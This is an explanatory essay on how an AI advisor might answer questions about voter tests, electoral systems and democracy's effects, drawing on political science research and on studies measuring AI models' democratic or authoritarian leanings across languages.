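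With millions of voters, the theorem's result depends on tiny differences in competence. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is practically certain to be right and a test would be pointless, but at 49 per cent the majority is practically certain to be wrong. Nobody can measure voters' competence that finely, or agree on the right answers to measure it against.

The independence assumption is the biggest problem. Voters watch the same news, hear the same slogans and believe the same official statistics. A secret ballot stops them copying one another but doesn't remove these shared influences. Suppose that in four elections out of five the public information is sound and each voter is right 70 per cent of the time. In the fifth it's misleading, perhaps because the government has hidden a debt crisis, and each voter is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each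 voter is right 60 per cent of the time on average, but the majority is almost always right in the first four elections and almost always wrong in the fifth. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 80 per cent instead of 98, and would be no higher with a hundred million voters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why more careful assumptions don't easily rescue the original result. Voters may be independent once all their shared influences are held fixed, but some of those influences are misleading, and in those cases voters are more likely to be wrong than right. One can usually defend the independence assumption or the competence assumption, but not both. The entry rejects the claim that very large groups become infallible but accepts that larger groups may still be more reliable.

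Experts can share mistakes too. If three economists learned the same faulty model, consulting all three is little better than consulting one. A voting test based on that model would select voters who make the same error.

Some democrats rely on diversity instead of independence. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that discussion filters out bad ideas, so one more uninformed voice at worst delays the conclusion, while an epistocracy will eventually miss something that the excluded people knew. She draws on the Hong-Page theorem, under which a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals in certain conditions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that those conditions require some selection of participants, and that adding the wrong ones can leave the group stuck on a poor solution. So an advisor shouldn't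 tell a user that mathematics has settled the question for either side.

### What happened when American states tested voters

In 1890 Mississippi adopted a constitution that required voters to be able to read any section of it, or to understand or give a "reasonable interpretation" of a section read to them. The local registrar chose the section and judged the answer. Louisiana followed in 1898 with literacy and property requirements, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, when hardly any Black men could. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900.

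In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld a North Carolina literacy test on the assumption that officials applied it fairly. Six years later Justice Hugo Black called Louisiana's requirement that applicants interpret the constitution "not a test but a trap", and the Court struck it down because registrars had failed highly educated Black applicants.

Louisiana had by then introduced a more objective "citizenship" test, about as close as any state has come to the test in the question. The courts barred it in 21 parishes until all voters there had re-registered. White residents had already registered under easier rules, so the new test would have applied mainly to the people the old one had kept out. Even a fairly marked civics test can discriminate if existing voters don't have to take it.

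Congress suspended such tests across much of the South in the Voting Rights Act of 1965, extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents who were registered rose from about 7 per cent before the Act to about 60 per cent in 1967.

This record doesn't prove that every exam would go the same way. Brennan accepts that a ruling party might use an exam against its opponents, and that the places most in need of one would be the worst at running it. He suggests a trial in a state with relatively little corruption, such as New Hampshire, and hopes that citizens would protect an exam more carefully than they protect other institutions. Mississippi's experience casts doubt on that hope, because the people with most reason to complain had lost the vote, and many of those who kept it wanted the others excluded.

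Brennan also argues that if a disadvantaged minority failed the exam more often, the injustice would be its poor schooling, not the exam, just as nobody blames medical degrees when few of its members become surgeons. But people who failed the exam couldn't vote for better schools, which a minority with few surgeons can still do.

### The limits that democracies still dispute

Hardly anyone wants toddlers to vote, so the arguments against a civics test can't rule out every limit on voting. Germany lets people vote at 16 in European elections but not in federal ones. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that prisoners serving long sentences must be able to vote, while in the United States only Maine, Vermont and the District of Columbia let everyone in prison vote. New Zealand lets permanent residents who aren't citizens vote in national elections.

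Some of these rules were on US ballots in November 2026. Democracy Docket's *Democracy is on the ballot* (2026) reported that several states were asking voters to add bans on non-citizen voting to their state constitutions, while Virginians were considering whether to restore the vote to people with criminal convictions. Civil rights groups warned that the citizenship measures could keep millions of Americans from voting, according to ABC News' *Voters weigh citizenship amendments as Trump fans fears of noncitizen election fraud* (2026).

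By contrast, few people in a democracy will now defend limiting the vote by race, sex or property. But unpopularity doesn't make these limits wrong. In 1900 most democracies excluded women, and an advisor that followed majority opinion would have called that question settled too. Three differences better explain why these limits are wrong.

| Limit | Usual reason for it | When it ends | Room for officials to abuse it |
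|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Judgement develops as people grow up | On a fixed birthday | Very little |
| Imprisonment | Offenders have broken the common rules | Usually on release, in some places never | Some, through the choice of crimes |
| Foreign nationality | Voters should be lasting members of the country | On naturalisation, if the country allows it | Some, through the citizenship rules |
| Civics test | Voters need knowledge | When the person passes | A great deal, through the questions and marking |
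| Property | Owners have a stake in the country | When the person becomes rich enough | Some, through the threshold |
| Race or sex | Supposed inferiority | Never | The rule itself names its victims |

A voting age treats everyone alike over a lifetime. Each person spends the same number of years without a vote, so it doesn't create a class of adults who never share in ruling. This is the best answer to Brennan's claim that an exam would be no worse than a voting age. People with little schooling or little time might fail an exam all their lives, even if they could retake it. It's also much easier to grade an essay on the separation of powers unfairly than to apply an age limit unfairly.

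Race and sex are bad grounds for denying someone the vote because they have nothing to do with competence or membership, and people don't outgrow them as they outgrow childhood. Lack of property is little better as a reason, since tenants have to obey the law and can be as wise as their landlords.

The disputed limits fall in between. Barring a burglar from voting during a two-year sentence is easier to defend than barring him for life. Keeping tourists off the electoral roll needs no defence, but a foreign resident who has paid taxes for 20 years in a country that refuses her citizenship has much the same complaint as the tenant. The case for a voting age of 16 rather than 18 depends on how well 16-year-olds judge political questions, and on whether it matters much if the age is set two years too high or too low. Informed people can disagree about these questions.

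Unlike a racial limit, a civics test has a legitimate aim, but it would exclude similar groups of people to the condemned limits and be similarly easy for officials to abuse. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, rejected such tests along with other limits in 1996, when it called literacy, educational and property requirements for voting unreasonable.

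### Three answers to the same question

A neutral advisor might reply:

> Supporters of a civics test argue that voters have power over other people and should know the basics before they use it, as drivers must. Some also think a test would encourage people to learn how their government works. Opponents argue that everyone who has to obey the law should have an equal say in it, that knowing facts doesn't guarantee good judgement, and that officials could use the test against their rivals, as some US states did with literacy tests. Some proposals fall in between, such as giving extra votes to people who pass. Your view may depend on whether you see voting mainly as a right or as a responsibility.

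Democratic deference would produce something like this:

> You and your fellow citizens should settle the rules for voting, not me. But a voting test differs from a tax rate because people who failed it would lose their say in every later decision, including whether to keep the test, so a majority vote for it wouldn't give them much reason to accept it. In the United States, federal law also forbids such tests. If you want better-informed voters, I can help you plan civics classes, a plain-language voter guide or a citizens' assembly, none of which would take away anyone's vote.

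An advisor committed to honest analysis would say what it thought:

> No. I'm nearly certain that a test would exclude people with less schooling more than others, and confident that some governments would abuse it, because several US states did. I'm unsure whether it would lead to better decisions. Nobody has shown that people who pass would vote better, and a test might favour committed partisans. My answer also rests on the value judgement that adults who must obey the laws should share in making them. Jason Brennan makes the best opposing argument, which is that voters can seriously harm others, who have a right to competent decisions. I'd reconsider if there were strong evidence that a fairly run test prevented such harm, though I'd still want to know who was protecting the people it excluded.

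The neutral reply is accurate and could help a student prepare for a debate, but it leaves out how strong the arguments are. A reader might conclude that experts are evenly divided, because the reply omits that the leading advocate of epistocracy considers the evidence insufficient and that a UN committee has called educational requirements for voting unreasonable. If universal suffrage falls under OpenAI's exception for fundamental rights, the neutral reply is also the wrong one to give.

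The deferential advisor explains why a majority can't simply vote the test through, which the other two barely mention, but doesn't say whether a test would work. The advisor also assumes that everyone should have an equal say, which a user who has read Brennan might dispute. "Let the citizens settle it" is also less helpful on the voting age, since everyone who votes on it will already be old enough to vote.

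Honest analysis gives this user the most useful information because it shows which claims are well supported and which are guesses. But it offers little guidance on who is entitled to decide, and if a country treated the advisor's "no" as final, a machine would be deciding who can vote there. Readers also have to trust the advisor's judgment about which evidence matters.

The views differ less when the arguments are more evenly balanced. If asked whether the voting age should be 16 or 18, an honest advisor might say it leans slightly towards 16 but wouldn't argue hard with anyone who preferred 18. A neutral advisor would give the same arguments without stating a preference, and the difference would matter very little.

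### How models answer is not yet known

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of what AI models say about epistocracy or a civics test for voters. The nearest evidence comes from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. It includes a question on whether foreigners should be able to vote in local elections after ten years in the country. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used that question only as background, showing models how Swiss politicians had answered it and similar questions before measuring bias on seven unrelated statements.

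Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the questionnaire to 66 models, but the results cover their overall political position, not their views on who should vote. Barmettler also had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their questionnaire answers didn't predict their votes. They agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and with centrist parties on the referendums. So a model that endorsed universal suffrage in the abstract might still recommend a particular restriction on voting when a user showed it the official leaflet.

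One of the models, Grok 4.20, voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they came from the left or the right. Such a model would probably reject both a civics test for voters and lowering the voting age to 16. A researcher who asked only about the test could easily mistake a general tendency to reject change for a commitment to equal suffrage.

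## How much is known about which institutions work

Political scientists and economists have spent decades comparing countries to learn what effects different institutions have. Some of their findings are fairly solid and others are little better than guesses, so an advisor needs to know how far to trust each one.

### Does democracy raise income?

Most rich countries are democracies, but wealth may help democracies survive, so the pattern alone doesn't show that democracy makes countries rich. Dictatorships also often fall during a slump, so anyone who simply compares the economy before and after could credit the new democracy with a recovery that was coming anyway, or blame it for a slump that began under the dictatorship.

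The best-known attempt to solve these problems is *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019). They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. They compared each country with its own past, removed changes that affected every country in the same year, and adjusted for income in the four previous years to account for the slump. By their estimate, becoming a democracy made a country about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Another method, based on regional waves of democratisation, gave about 25 per cent.

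Their method assumes that world economic growth lifts every country equally. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reran the analysis on the same data without that assumption, because some countries are better placed than others to use new technology. This changed the results a lot. They also had to drop 27 countries with too few years of data, but that alone made almost no difference.

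| What the method allows for | Countries | Long-run effect on income (roughly per cent) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all countries | 175 | 21.2 | 7.2 |
| Original method, fewer countries | 148 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| World growth helps some countries more | 148 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Economies also adjust at different speeds | 148 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Democracy's effect also varies by country | 73 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

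Researchers generally rule out chance only when an estimate is at least about twice its standard error. The original estimate is well above that threshold, and the last three are below it, although all of them are positive. The last row covers only the 73 countries that changed regime during the period, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Other re-examinations have found both larger and smaller effects. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) estimated the long-run effect at 16 and 21 per cent using two standard methods, and both estimates rose to about 25 or 26 per cent after correction for the methods' known statistical biases. Eberhardt's comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, which has the same title, found that leaving out a few observations could change the result, and that a more flexible method gave a positive effect about half as large. According to The Living Library's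 *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper used the judgments of 165 country experts to identify which transitions had economic causes, and found that growth did not improve after transitions with other causes.

*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. Narita predicted each country's current level of democracy from historical facts such as the death rates of European colonists, and compared these predictions with growth from 2001 to 2019. The paper estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year. Satellite images of night-time lights gave a similar result, so dictators' inflated statistics can't explain it. But colonial history could affect growth today in many ways besides democracy. The estimate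 also seems too large. Narita puts the gap between China and the United States at three standard deviations, which implies a difference of 6.6 points of growth a year. That is nearly the whole difference between the two countries' growth rates in this period, which leaves little of it to be explained by China having started much poorer.

Users who bring up China or Singapore may be asking the wrong question, because growth may depend less on whether a country is a democracy than on whether institutions limit its ruler. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates dictatorships run by one person or a small clique from those where a party or other institution limits the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. The researchers also tried eight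 lists of which countries count as autocracies, a judgement that AI models are now sometimes asked to make. Autocracies did significantly worse than democracies on five of the lists, and wherever a penalty appeared, it came from the personalist regimes. Institutionalised autocracy is still a risky choice, because nobody can guarantee that it will stay institutionalised. Blattman and his co-authors point out that Xi Jinping has been removing the checks on his own power.

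An advisor can therefore say that most of this research finds a positive average effect, but that its size could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 per cent and that some good studies find none. It shouldn't promise that elections will make a country rich. Acemoglu and his co-authors note that democratisation would bring North Korea closer to the average of the electoral democracies in their data, which include Bangladesh and Nepal, but would not turn it into South Korea.

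### Does democracy prevent famine?

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in 1999 that there had never been "a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". *Democracies and Famines* sets out Sen's reasons: a free press raises the alarm, opposition politicians attack the government for doing too little, and voters can remove it. China's famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions of people while local officials reported record harvests. About two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, but India has had no famine on the scale of China's since independence.

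Whether Sen's "never" is right depends on what counts as a famine. People starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Our World in Data notes that many observers called the Niger crisis a famine, but also that modern definitions include conditions that were once close to normal in much of the world. The main list in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher 2025) covers only events that killed at least 100,000 people. Estimates of the deaths in Malawi range from a few hundred to a few thousand, far below that threshold. But even by this standard, Sen's "never" may be wrong, because some estimates of deaths in the 1972–73 drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra exceed 100,000.

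The claim that democracies have fewer famine deaths than autocracies is better supported than the claim that they have none. *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* examined developing countries between 1972 and 2000 and found that famine deaths occurred in democracies but were lower than in autocracies. Large amounts of food aid also saved more lives in democracies. *Food aid shocks and food insecurity* reports that when food aid suddenly falls, democratic leaders, unlike authoritarian ones, act to protect people's food supply.

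Some evidence also supports the role Sen gave to the press. In *Famine in the Dark*, de Waal mapped recent food crises and found that the authorities had restricted humanitarian data in almost all of them. The exception was Madagascar, where drought was the only cause and far fewer people died. However, a government that is starving its enemies has reason to hide it, so censorship may be a result of such a policy as well as a cause of famine.

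Of the four claims examined here, this one has the strongest support, provided the advisor says famine is "much less likely" in a democracy, not "impossible". War and poverty also cause famines, and both are more common outside democracies, so regime type doesn't explain the whole difference. A democracy can also prevent famine without ending hunger, and Sen often pointed out that Indian democracy had done far less about everyday malnutrition.

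### Are presidential systems more fragile?

In 1990 the political scientist Juan Linz argued that presidential government puts democracy at risk. *Breakdown, Cooperation, or Backsliding* summarises his argument. A prime minister without a majority must find coalition partners or lose office, but a president can stay in office without any support in the legislature. The president and the legislature then block each other. The legislature can't remove the president with a vote of no confidence, and the president's term may have years to run, so somebody may be tempted to end the deadlock by force.

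Linz warned that deadlock between a president and a legislature can bring down a democracy, and South Korea came close to this in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who faced a parliament controlled by the opposition, declared martial law. Parliament voted it down within hours, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and South Korea remained a democracy.

Nobody disputes that presidential democracies have failed more often than parliamentary ones. In 1996 Adam Przeworski and three colleagues, including José Antonio Cheibub, calculated that the expected life of a presidential democracy was less than 20 years and that of a parliamentary one about 71. In *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), Cheibub called the United States the only long-lived presidential democracy, though Costa Rica's has lasted since 1949.

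Cheibub nevertheless thinks Linz was wrong about why presidential democracies break down. Presidential systems are most common in Latin America, where armies have often seized power, and democracies that follow military rule tend to be unstable whatever their constitution. If the generals would have overthrown a prime minister just as readily, the presidential system did not cause the breakdowns.

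Researchers haven't settled which part of presidentialism does the damage. One popular theory is that the problem is presidents with too much constitutional power. *Revisiting Shugart and Carey’s Relation of Executive Powers and Democratic Breakdown* tested this by looking at how a president's powers combine, instead of adding them up, and found little support for it. There is better evidence for a milder effect. Casal Bértoa and Weber, in *Presidential Elections and European Party Systems (1848–2020)*, conclude that electing a president makes it harder for parties to form stable, predictable alliances.

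People care about economic growth as well as fragility. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) cites research by Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini in which new presidential democracies grew faster than new parliamentary ones. Power grabs can also happen in parliamentary systems. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's alliance won 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary and more than two thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution without any other party's support.

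So an advisor can state the difference in survival as a fact, but it should present Linz's explanation as a serious possibility that specialists still dispute.

### Do proportional systems govern better?

*Patterns of democracy* (Lijphart, 2012) compares 36 democracies and concludes that the more consensual ones governed at least as well as the others and represented their citizens better. This challenges the common assumption that every country, like the divided country in the earlier example, must give up some representation to get an effective government.

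With only 36 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant by the usual test, which means the institution must account for at least a tenth of the variation between countries. Many real effects would be too small to detect, and one or two unusual countries could create a false one.

Lijphart's categories also cover much more than electoral systems. He defines consensus democracy by features that include coalition cabinets, a balance of power between government and parliament, several parties, proportional representation, and organised bargaining between interest groups. If consensus democracies have lower inflation, the reason might be the electoral system or regular talks between unions and employers, and a country that changes only its voting rules won't acquire trade unions like Sweden's. To distinguish between these explanations, the political scientist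 Giuliani repeated part of the analysis with interest groups separated from the other institutions.

The right choice may also depend on how divided the country is. Lijphart (2000) considered both presidential government and majoritarian elections especially unsuitable for ethnically divided societies. Andeweg's *Lijphart versus Lijphart* focused on the drawbacks of consensus democracy in homogeneous societies. Where there are no hostile communities to reconcile, permanent coalitions can leave voters unable to vote any party out of government.

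There is much less doubt about how electoral systems turn votes into seats. New Zealand's National Party won 50 of 99 seats with 35 per cent of the vote in 1993. In 1996, under a new proportional system, it won 44 of 120 seats with 34 per cent. An advisor can be nearly certain that proportional representation will bring parties' shares of seats closer to their shares of the vote, but has only weak evidence that the resulting governments will perform better.

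### From many countries to one

A user almost always wants to know about one country, and cross-country research is a weak guide to that.

The evidence is limited partly because there are only about 200 countries, and most of them rarely change their institutions. In Pesaran and Smith's data, 75 of 148 countries never changed regime in half a century. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, measured how much this matters. He paired real income histories with real histories of democracy at random, which removed any link between the two. He then added an artificial effect of democracy and counted how often the standard method detected it. The method found the effect in 80 per cent of attempts only when democracies were made about 16 per cent richer. If the true effect is only 5 per cent, the method will usually miss it, and statistically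 significant results will exaggerate it by 250 per cent on average.

Doucette also tested whether the method could detect that democracy works better in one group of countries than in another. It couldn't, even when he set the effect to double the average in one group and zero in the other. But most users are asking whether an institution would work in a country like theirs.

Another reason is that politicians choose institutions, so researchers can't assign them at random as they can a drug. Abebe, Hickey and colleagues, in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, describe one such choice in Bangladesh after the 2024 uprising. Proportional representation for parliament was popular, but the major parties resisted it. The reform commission instead proposed keeping district elections for the first chamber and adding a more inclusive second one. In February 2026 the Bangladesh Nationalist Party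 won more than two thirds of the seats with just under half the vote. The reforms now depend on that party, which has reservations about the second chamber. The strength of the major parties helped keep district elections in place, and it could also cause bad government on its own. If Bangladesh is badly governed in ten years, a researcher may therefore blame district elections for problems that the parties' strength caused.

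The same institution can also have opposite effects in different places. Democracy Action Lab describes a review of 188 studies in which democracy was associated with higher growth in sub-Saharan Africa and lower growth in South Asia. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) similarly reports that income had a negative effect on democracy in poor countries and a positive effect in richer ones, so a standard model that estimated a single effect found almost none.

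Averages hide such differences. Suppose democracy makes seven countries 15 per cent richer and three countries 15 per cent poorer. The average gain is 6 per cent, about what Pesaran and Smith found, but no country gains 6 per cent. A user can't learn from the average which group their country belongs to.

Comparisons are still useful for finding options and spotting dangers. Ali Riaz, who chaired the Bangladeshi commission, said it did not want to copy foreign systems. It identified the country's problems through public consultation, then looked abroad for possible solutions, often to neighbours such as Nepal and Sri Lanka. It also proposed a term limit for prime ministers, which few parliamentary systems have. An AI advisor could work in the same order. It would be better at suggesting what might go wrong with a clause than at predicting its effect on the economy.

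### What arithmetic can settle

Some facts about institutions don't depend on any of this research. For example, many countries with proportional representation use the D'Hondt method, which divides each party's vote by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives a party one seat for each of its results that ranks high enough to fill the available seats. If three parties win 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the vote and there are ten seats, the ten largest results give them five, three and two seats.

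| Vote | ÷ 1 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 (1st seat) | 22.5 (3rd) | 15 (6th) | 11.25 (8th) | 9 (10th) |
| 35 | 35 (2nd) | 17.5 (5th) | 11.67 (7th) | 8.75 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 (4th) | 10 (9th) | 6.67 | 5 | 4 |

The parties get 5, 3 and 2 seats. An exactly proportional result would be 4.5, 3.5 and 2, but D'Hondt gives the last seat to the largest party because its quotient of 9 narrowly beats the second party's 8.75. Under the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses and which divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, those two parties would tie for the last seat.

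If the country used ten single-member districts instead, with the same split in each, the largest party would win all ten seats, just as it won all 100 in the divided country.

These results are certain as long as the votes stay the same, but a new system gives parties and voters reasons to behave differently. If the two smaller parties merged and kept all their voters, they would win every district by 55 to 45 and go from no seats to all ten. Under D'Hondt, the same merger would give them six seats instead of five. District elections therefore give small parties a much stronger reason to merge. Whether they do so depends on whether their leaders and voters can tolerate each other, which no formula can predict.

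### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 as proof that democracy can't work. The problem behind it is easier to see with an example. Imagine that a country is choosing between a presidential, a parliamentary and a mixed system, and that its voters rank them like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
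|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Presidential | Parliamentary | Mixed |
| 35% | Parliamentary | Mixed | Presidential |
| 20% | Mixed | Presidential | Parliamentary |

A majority of 65 per cent prefers a presidential system to a parliamentary one, 80 per cent prefer parliamentary to mixed, and 55 per cent prefer mixed to presidential. These majority preferences form a cycle. If the country votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the constitution.

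Arrow showed that no clever rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, without circles, whatever the voters' own rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
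- No single voter always gets their way.

For example, choosing the option with the most first preferences breaks the third condition. In the table, the presidential option wins with 45 per cent. If the losing parliamentary option drops out, its supporters move to the mixed option, which then wins by 55 to 45.

Some voting systems break the theorem's conditions more often or more harmfully than others, so it doesn't show that they are all equally bad. The theorem doesn't apply to choices between two options, where majority rule works well. It also doesn't apply when voters' preferences follow a single scale, such as from left to right, because majority preferences then don't form cycles. Rules that let voters score each option fall outside the theorem too, because scores contain more information than rankings, though voters can still gain by exaggerating their scores. The theorem doesn't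 support dictatorship either, since a dictator's ranking meets the first three conditions only because it ignores everyone else's.

### Should my country adopt a presidential system?

A good answer to this question mixes several kinds of claim, and a user who can't tell them apart may trust all of them equally. The reply below gives a conditional recommendation and labels each statement by the kind of claim it makes.

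> In a presidential system, the head of government serves a fixed term, and parliament can't remove that person just for losing its support. **(Fact)** Since 1945, presidential democracies have broken down more often than parliamentary ones. **(Fact)** The system itself may be partly to blame, because a president and a hostile parliament can reach a deadlock that has no lawful solution until the next election. **(Contested finding)** Or presidential systems may simply be more common in countries where the army was already likely to take over. **(Contested finding)** I find the second explanation a little more convincing, but not enough to base a constitution on it. **(My reading of a contested finding)** If your country has a parliamentary system that changes governments peacefully, I'd keep it, because I think avoiding even a small extra risk to democracy matters more than having a stronger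 leader. **(Value judgement)** If you care most about voting for the head of government yourself, a presidential system would serve that aim better. **(Fact, if that is your aim)** I'd then also want strong courts and a firm term limit, because I'd rather have a slower government than one nobody can stop. **(Value judgement)** Which country are you asking about? My answer could change depending on whether one party usually wins a majority there, or whether the army has ever governed.

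## What AI models say about democracy and autocracy

Even a carefully labelled answer about presidential systems depends on the model's judgement, which may be slanted. A *regime leaning* is a measurable tendency of a model to favour democratic or authoritarian rule, leaders or values. Researchers have looked for such leanings by using personality questionnaires, opinion-poll questions and writing tasks, and by asking the same question in two languages. Most of the tested models favour democracy in general, but their answers about particular countries can change with the language of the question.

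### Agreeing with authoritarian statements

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on eight models in English and Mandarin. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

The first test used the F-scale, a questionnaire from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes in people. Each model rated its agreement with 30 statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), so an average below 3.5 means the model leaned towards disagreeing. In English, Claude averaged 1.89 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.03, while people in the 1950s averaged about 3.84. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin than in English, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama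 had the highest score, 3.86 in Mandarin.

Many of the F-scale's 30 statements have little to do with government. For example, Llama's agreement that an insult to our honour should always be punished rose from 1.33 in English to 3.00 in Mandarin. The statement that a country needs "a few courageous, tireless, devoted leaders" more than it needs laws is much closer to a question about regimes. Llama gave it 4.00 in both languages, and Claude's agreement fell slightly, from 2.00 in English to 1.67 in Mandarin. These are only two statements, but they show that a higher F-scale score need not mean more support for strongman rule.

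Another weakness of the F-scale is that agreeing is always the authoritarian answer, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look authoritarian. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, later updated with 2026 models) avoids this problem by putting each statement about disputes between the United States and China to the models twice, the second time with its meaning reversed. For example, if a model agrees that a US promise to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and also agrees with the reverse, its answers count as +1 and −1 and cancel out. France's Mistral Small agreed more readily than any other model but came out neutral on this measure, whereas China's Qwen3.6 Plus still leaned towards China. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not reverse the F-scale statements, so some of the agreement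 they found may reflect a general tendency to agree.

### Rating the world's leaders

In their second test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the models about the current leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy and whether it thought the leader was honest or could get things done. The models answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to evenly spaced scores from −1 for the least favourable answer to +1 for the most favourable. They then compared the scores for leaders of democracies and autocracies, as classified by V-Dem, a research project that rates how democratic countries are.

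| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
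| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Every model rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. But six of the eight also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin, so part of the difference is that the Mandarin answers were more favourable to leaders in general. The gap between the two groups was smaller in Mandarin for six models and slightly larger for Gemini and Grok. All eight rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones on average in both languages. The results for Claude and Grok are less reliable because these models often refused to answer.

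The scores also mix approval of a leader with approval of a regime. Someone who hates one-party rule can still think a dictator communicates well and gets things done, and saying either would raise the dictator's score.

### Does naming a role model show a preference?

In the third test, the researchers asked each model, without mentioning politics, to name role models for 222 nationalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the political figures on the lists as democratic or authoritarian. On average, 35.9 per cent of the political figures in the English answers were authoritarian, compared with 42.0 per cent in the Mandarin answers. Most of the role models weren't politicians, so authoritarians made up about 14 per cent of all the names in English and 19 per cent in Mandarin. The authoritarians named included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad.

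Some of this reflects history rather than preference. Many countries have had few democratic rulers or none, and in countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2 per cent of the political role models were authoritarian. The classification was also strict. Gemini was told to label a member of a government as authoritarian if that government severely violated any of several conditions, including that most adults could vote. Taken literally, these instructions would classify George Washington as an authoritarian, because most of the adults he governed were women or enslaved people, and hardly any of them could vote.

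A smaller experiment provides the best evidence on whether the lists show a preference. The researchers reworded the request for three models and 20 countries. The table gives the share of political figures who counted as authoritarian.

| Model and language | "Role model" | "Role model", with a definition | "Famous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, English | 33.3% | 18.8% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, Mandarin | 62.5% | 35.3% | 70.0% |
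| Llama 4 Maverick, English | 30.8% | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Mandarin | 63.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, English | 33.3% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o, Mandarin | 42.9% | 30.8% | 55.0% |

In every case, the models named a larger share of authoritarians when asked for famous people than when asked for role models. They were therefore leaving some dictators out of the role-model lists, which isn't what one would expect from a model that favoured dictatorship. But they still named too many: two thirds of the politicians on Llama's Mandarin list were authoritarian, even though the definition made clear that a role model is someone with a positive influence. Assad is a bad answer to a pupil who asks for Syrian role models, whether the model favours dictators or fails to distinguish important people from admirable ones.

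### Six models in six languages

*Artificial Authority* (Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, 2025) looked for differences between countries by putting 40 questions to six models, each in the main language of the country that developed it. The questions came from two psychological scales and two international surveys. The study combined the results into an index of democratic orientation, on which Poland's PLLuM scored 100, France's Le Chat 95.7, ChatGPT 78.7, DeepSeek 33.0, Russia's GigaChat 19.8 and JAIS, from the United Arab Emirates, 0.

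The zero is less alarming than it looks because the researchers scaled the index so that the lowest of the six models would get 0 and the highest 100. JAIS gave honest elections, a free press and other democratic principles 89 out of 90 points for importance, one fewer than ChatGPT.

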